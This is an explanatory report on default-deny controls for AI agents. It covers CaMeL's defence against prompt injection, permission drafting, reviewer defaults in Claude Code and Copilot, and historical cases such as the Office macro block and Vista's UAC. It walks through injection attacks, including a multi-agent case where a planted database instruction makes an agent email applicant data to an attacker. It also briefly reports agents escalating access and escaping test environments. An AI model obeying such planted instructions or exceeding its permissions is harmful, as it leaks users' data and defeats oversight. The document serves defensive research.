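CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this to agents. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

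1. One model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program. The program will fetch the last email, find the address in it and send the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email but doesn't show it to the first model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The software labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
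5. Before sending, the software checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If Bob's address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it may mislead the second model, but that model has no tools. The first model never receives the instruction, so the program doesn't change. The attacker can still make the second model return a false address, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 without labels.

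### What CaMeL costs

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs comparably to an unprotected agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent, but no figure for an unprotected agent. Later tests showed a substantial loss in performance.

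Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran teams of agents under CaMeL without any rules about data, so their results show the effect of planning before reading. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the first model had to write its program before seeing any data. When a result showed that the task needed another step, an unprotected agent could add it, but CaMeL could not. This supports the argument that people can't list an agent's needs in advance, though the smaller loss for stronger models suggests that they anticipate more.

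In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands tested the rules about data on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the rules on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as without them. The rules blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But with one of the models, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 of the harder attacks without the rules. In about two-thirds of the benchmark's pairings of task and attack, the attack required an action that the program would never contain, so planning first was normally enough to stop it.

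Using the rules to stop the last few of these attacks meant giving up half the tasks. Most people using an agent for office work probably wouldn't accept that, but a bank might, because one fraudulent payment can cost more than many unfinished tasks and real attackers may design better attacks than the benchmark's.

Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can explicitly mark a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, for example when the user asks it to pay the bill in a file. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its rules on, and resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the user chose to have the agent act on the file's instructions.

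### Labels across several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three such agents, one to read a database, one to send notifications and one to direct the other two. They asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The directing agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent then wrote a program that sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

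The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the fix. The fix lowered completion of the equipment tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

Labels also tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. Once an agent has read a salary file, a cautious system treats everything it later writes as sensitive, and the next agent to read that output inherits the label. More and more harmless actions then break the rules. Gregory and colleagues simulated this in teams with different structures, without running language models. Routing everything through a central agent spread labels further, because that agent picked up every label it passed on. Connecting agents directly helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow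 with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement reliably prevented the problem.

A system could instead keep only the labels of inputs that influenced its output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs those are. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than six of seven other methods by a statistically significant margin, and no attack got past a rule against untrusted data. But a wrong estimate can remove the label from private data, so the method gives up some certainty to reduce false denials.

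Information-flow control applies default-deny to data as well as actions, and it can catch harm that a list of allowed tools or hosts would miss. It suits an agent that has a narrow job and handles valuable secrets better than it suits a general assistant.

### Letting an agent draft its own permissions

Agents also reduce some of the old problems with default-deny. A refused packet or script can't explain what it was trying to do, but an agent can read the reason for a refusal and often continue another way, or draft a request for the access it needs. A model can search the documentation for every task in seconds, so good drafts would remove much of the work that led Android and cloud developers to grant too much access.

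There is limited evidence that such drafts are narrow enough. In the MiniScope tests, even the better models sometimes requested more access than a plan needed. In Progent's tests, model-written rules stopped most attacks, but that doesn't show how much unneeded access they left open. A draft that permits unneeded deletion loses no points if no attack in the benchmark tries to delete anything. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests also examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible. Drafts may be worst after a failed call, when the models in the study of 544 tasks were most likely to escalate.

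An agent should not approve its own draft, because whatever misled it during writing can mislead it again during review. That could be a prompt injection or the wish to finish a task after several failures. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent use its permission from authority to extend that permission. If a user allows a report to go to the contact at a partner company, the agent can use a trusted directory to establish that the contact is Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob would add a new recipient, which only someone with authority over the report can approve. Restricting the form of the answer doesn't help, because even a bare "yes" to "is this draft approved for release?" can send confidential data out of the company.

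Even when a user approves a narrow request, the software carrying it out can give the agent broader permission. The user may approve sending one summary to Alice, while the agent receives a credential that lets it send any email. If the agent then emails Bob, the mail service will find the credential valid and deliver the message. To prevent this, either the service has to check the recipient and contents, or the harness has to check them before the request leaves.

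## Changing a default that people already depend on

The maker of a new agent can enforce narrow permissions before anyone relies on broad ones. Changing the default in a product people already use is harder, because some of their work depends on access the new rule would refuse, and they may not know this until the work stops. Microsoft tried to restrict administrator rights in Windows and macros in Office, but retreated both times because of complaints, for many years with Windows and about three weeks with Office.

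### Five steps, and where each one fails

The earlier cases suggest five steps for a switch, though few makers took all of them.

| Step | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the new rule would refuse | Southampton logged connections for months | The record misses rare jobs and may include an intruder's activity |
| Publish exceptions | Chrome kept a temporary list of popular plug-ins | Usage figures hide people with no alternative, such as Mexican taxpayers |
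| Apply the rule to new users | Azure made new networks private | Older networks stay open |
| Apply it to existing users | Windows XP's firewall came on with Service Pack 2 | Work stops, and complaints may force a retreat |
| Keep an override | Companies could delay Chrome's plug-in ban | People learn to use the override routinely |

The fourth step causes the most trouble because existing customers discover that something is closed when a job fails, whereas new customers can plan around it. But if a maker never takes this step, its oldest customers keep the weakest settings.

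### The Office macro block

A macro is a small program inside a document, such as one that builds a monthly report in a spreadsheet. Attackers have emailed documents with malicious macros since the 1990s. By 2022 Microsoft Office disabled macros when a document opened but showed an "Enable Content" button, and attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it. Office was default-deny with an approval prompt. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the prompt for files from the Internet.

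Office recognises these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains how Office decides what to do with a marked file.

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or company has marked as trusted, its macros run.
2. If a trusted publisher has signed the macros, they run.
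3. If the company has set its own policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled the file's macros before the change, they still run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks them.

The new warning has no button to enable the macros. A user who trusts the file has to open its properties and tick a box marked "Unblock", which is hard to do by reflex. The fourth rule exempted files that people already used.

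Microsoft left much of the first step to its customers, telling companies to find out which departments used macros and to ask suppliers to sign their macros. The block reached a preview group in April and ordinary subscribers on the fastest update schedule in June.

In early July a customer, Vince Hardwick, noticed that the warning no longer appeared and asked why. A Microsoft employee replied on 6 July that the company had started rolling back the macro block "based on feedback received", and apologised that the rollback had begun before it was announced, The Hacker News (2022) reported. Hardwick's company had just paid for a certificate to sign its macros, according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns*. Another customer welcomed the rollback because small companies lacked the staff to manage the new rules.

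Microsoft said the rollback was temporary, and on 20 July it announced that the block would return (Sophos). Subscribers on the fastest update schedule got the block again a week later, and companies on slower schedules got it in October 2022 and January 2023. Microsoft said it had used the pause to clarify its instructions, for example for files on shared drives. The rule seems to have stayed the same, so poor explanation may have caused some of the complaints. The sudden reversal was hardest on customers who had prepared early, and others may have learned from it to wait next time.

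Some false denials were also hard to predict. In a comment on Microsoft's announcement, one administrator reported that the same attachment from a colleague carried the mark for some recipients and not for others. Another commenter, whose company made Excel reports, reported hearing from clients about the block every day.

### Attackers moved to other file types

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, measured the attackers' response and found that their use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reported just under 70 campaigns using VBA, the main type of macro, in the first month and about 21 in the last.

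Most of this decline came before the block reached most users. Proofpoint attributes this to attackers reacting to the announcements, including an earlier one about an older type of Excel macro. That is plausible, but a few large criminal groups strongly influence the figures, which count campaigns instead of victims.

Over the same period, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container, such as an ISO or RAR file, holds other files. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container, but the document inside might not have it, and Office didn't treat an unmarked document as coming from the Internet. Other attackers left out the document and used a shortcut that started the malware directly. Campaigns with shortcuts rose by 1,675%, presumably from a very low base.

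Microsoft's macro block closed one route and left others open, as Android did when it restricted access to its official functions but not its shared files. The block still seems to have made attacks harder. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) reported that macro use "collapsed" after the rollout, and Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no single technique had replaced macros. Attackers kept experimenting, which takes time and skill. Neither report establishes how many infections the block prevented.

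### Vista's prompts and Windows 7's retreat

Before Windows Vista, most people used an administrator account, and every program they ran had full administrator rights. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) ran programs with ordinary rights, even for an administrator. If a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve.

Ben Fathi, the vice president responsible for core Windows development, published Microsoft's figures in *User Account Control*, a blog post from October 2008.

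| | Vista's first months | August 2008, or after Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |
| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |

The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, largely because developers rewrote software that had never needed administrator rights. The prompts annoyed users, but they also put pressure on developers to fix the cause. Sessions with prompts also became less common partly because, as Fathi acknowledges, people install more software and change more settings when a PC is new.

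Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts, so Microsoft had much to fix in its own code. The prompts were also poorly worded. In a laboratory test, only 13% of people could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, compared with 83% for redesigned prompts.

Most people left UAC on despite the complaints. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* found it enabled in 88% of nine million home sessions in late 2007. But the approval rates suggest that many people approved prompts without considering them, and Fathi worried that they were responding out of habit.

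Windows 7 offered four levels of prompting, from a prompt for every system change to no prompts. Under the new default, Windows still prompted when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when the user changed Windows settings (Microsoft, *User Account Control (UAC)*). Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts (Computerworld).

In *Update on UAC* (February 2009), Jon DeVaan, another Microsoft executive, described the company's test of this default against Vista's. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about one session in seven under Vista's setting and one in 24 under the new one. Malware infections did not differ meaningfully between the two groups, but DeVaan did not say how many people took part or for how long, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference. He also argued that UAC was "not a security boundary",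 since clever malware could avoid any action that triggered a prompt.

To show users fewer prompts, Microsoft let some of Windows' own programs gain administrator rights automatically. Malware could then exploit those programs to gain the same rights without a prompt. SpecterOps' *Administrator Protection Review* (2025) traces these exceptions to the complaints about Vista.

Microsoft loosened the default for User Account Control (UAC) in a single release about 17 years ago, and is still trying to tighten it. In May 2025 it described a replacement that requires the user to authorise every administrator action, and said it hoped to turn this on by default "very soon" (Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025)). It included the feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it because of a reliability problem. In 2026 it began restoring the feature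 in test versions of Windows 11, but off by default, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* still advises against using it on PCs that need certain developer tools, including the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

### Automatic review becomes Claude Code's default

Anthropic had the same problem with approval prompts in Claude Code, where users approved 97% of them. It replaced most prompts with its automatic reviewer, which its own staff already used by default. Anthropic announced the change on 7 August 2026, and a week later it turned the reviewer on by default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging these customers for the text the reviewer processes, which removed one reason to turn it off.

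Anthropic at first kept the old default for customers who were on the Enterprise plan or used Claude through its API or another company's cloud, to give their administrators time to review the change. It planned to switch these customers within about a month. On 22 October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default, but by November the reviewer was on by default in Claude Code for every plan.

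Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch. This protected existing setups, but it did least for people who had chosen bypass mode and had no reviewer. The change mostly affected people who had never touched the setting and had been approving commands by hand.

Unlike Vista's prompts, the new default saves users work, so it should cause fewer complaints. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal by the reviewer. This figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct, though Anthropic takes it as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate work.

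Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve exfiltration, even at the user's request. Someone who wants to send code to an outside service has to leave automatic review or run the command by hand. Like the "Unblock" box in Office, this lets users override the default, but only deliberately. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Settings that employers control

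An override is less useful to an attacker or a tired employee if only an administrator can use it. Claude Code lets administrators choose the starting mode for everyone or turn automatic review off. Garner Health turned automatic review on for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-written lists of permitted commands.

GitHub gave administrators similar control over Copilot in stages. On 17 June 2026 it let them forbid bypass mode in Copilot's command-line version and in the code editor VS Code (GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026)). On 1 July it made a central settings file generally available. The file overrides the settings in users' own files, and Copilot fetches it every hour (GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026)).

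These controls did not yet cover the Copilot app or the cloud agent, so a developer could avoid them by switching to either one. GitHub (2026) extended the file to both on 27 July and described any program outside the policy as "a gap". In August it added central lists of allowed and forbidden MCP servers (GitHub's *Copilot on web expands conversation controls*).

In July, GitHub announced a move towards default-allow. Models that administrators had not configured would become available to all of a company's users on 26 August (Hyrax, *GitHub Copilot's August 26 Deadline*, 2026). If an administrator never opened the settings page, users would therefore get access to every new model.

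### Policies that fail without warning

A central policy can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an administrator forbids bypass mode but misspells the setting's name. If the agent ignores names it doesn't recognise, it starts normally and bypass mode stays available. Developers have no reason to complain, so the administrator still believes the ban is in force.

On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator that checks Copilot's central settings for such errors. According to Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, GitHub said that badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A validator can catch a misspelled name, but not a correctly written rule that permits too much.

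Convective, a consulting company, recommends starting a new session after every change to see which rules the agent has loaded, then having the agent try things it should not be able to do, such as opening a forbidden folder or contacting a blocked site. An administrator can keep these tests in a script and repeat them after each software update, when a rule may stop working.

Agents also differ in what they do when they can't enforce a rule. The sandbox that GitHub added to the Copilot app in September stops with an error if it cannot run, whereas Claude Code by default continues without its sandbox. GitHub's sandbox does not cover cloud sessions or remote computers, so a company that relies on it still has to check where else its agents run.

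### OpenClaw and the restrictions built around it

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to their messages and other accounts. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* describes it as having full access to files, the shell and the network. Users can add "skills" written by strangers, and these may be able to use all the agent's tools. OpenClaw has a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on (Auth0).

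Some owners made matters worse by leaving the agent's control page open to the Internet. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that a researcher had found hundreds of exposed servers in a quick search. Anyone who got in could read months of private messages and change what the owner saw.

By then OpenClaw's developers were working on safer default settings, according to SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* (2026). Some users had taken their own precautions. One customer of the password company 1Password first installed OpenClaw on a laptop, became alarmed at how much it could access, and moved it to a separate computer with its own email address and password account. The move protects the files on the laptop, but not anything the owner later shares with the agent.

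NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, the company's default-deny sandbox. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026) explains that NemoClaw checks a program's digital fingerprint as well as its location. An agent therefore can't get around a rule by replacing an approved program with another of the same name.

NemoClaw reverses OpenClaw's default for outbound access, but only for people who choose to install it. Someone who left a control page open to the Internet is probably less likely to look for a stricter version. The Windows XP firewall also protected only the people who chose to use it, until Microsoft turned it on for everyone. Only OpenClaw's developers can change OpenClaw's default for all its users in the same way.

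### Who could force stricter defaults

The makers of agents can act fastest, because they ship the settings. Companies that control a platform can also put pressure on other developers, as Google did when its Play store stopped accepting app updates built for old versions of Android. The makers of operating systems could require agents to run in a sandbox. This would risk breaking their customers' work, and Microsoft's two retreats show how much that risk can matter to a maker.

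Corporate buyers have influence too. Anthropic gave them extra time before changing its default, and GitHub built its central settings for them. A large customer could refuse to buy an agent whose bypass mode it can't disable. But buyers don't always want stricter rules, and some businesses objected to the macro block.

Standards bodies can recommend a default but can't impose it. CISA, for example, agreed with NIST's advice on firewalls but thought it impractical to impose on US agencies. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes tool misuse in its list for agents. Akamai uses that category to argue for replacing a general shell tool with specific, pre-approved commands. Such advice has more influence when a buyer writes it into a contract.

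Regulators can compel companies to act. Reuters reported in early December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed that agents left test environments and reached other systems. But rules about how companies contain their own tests might not change the default settings their customers receive.
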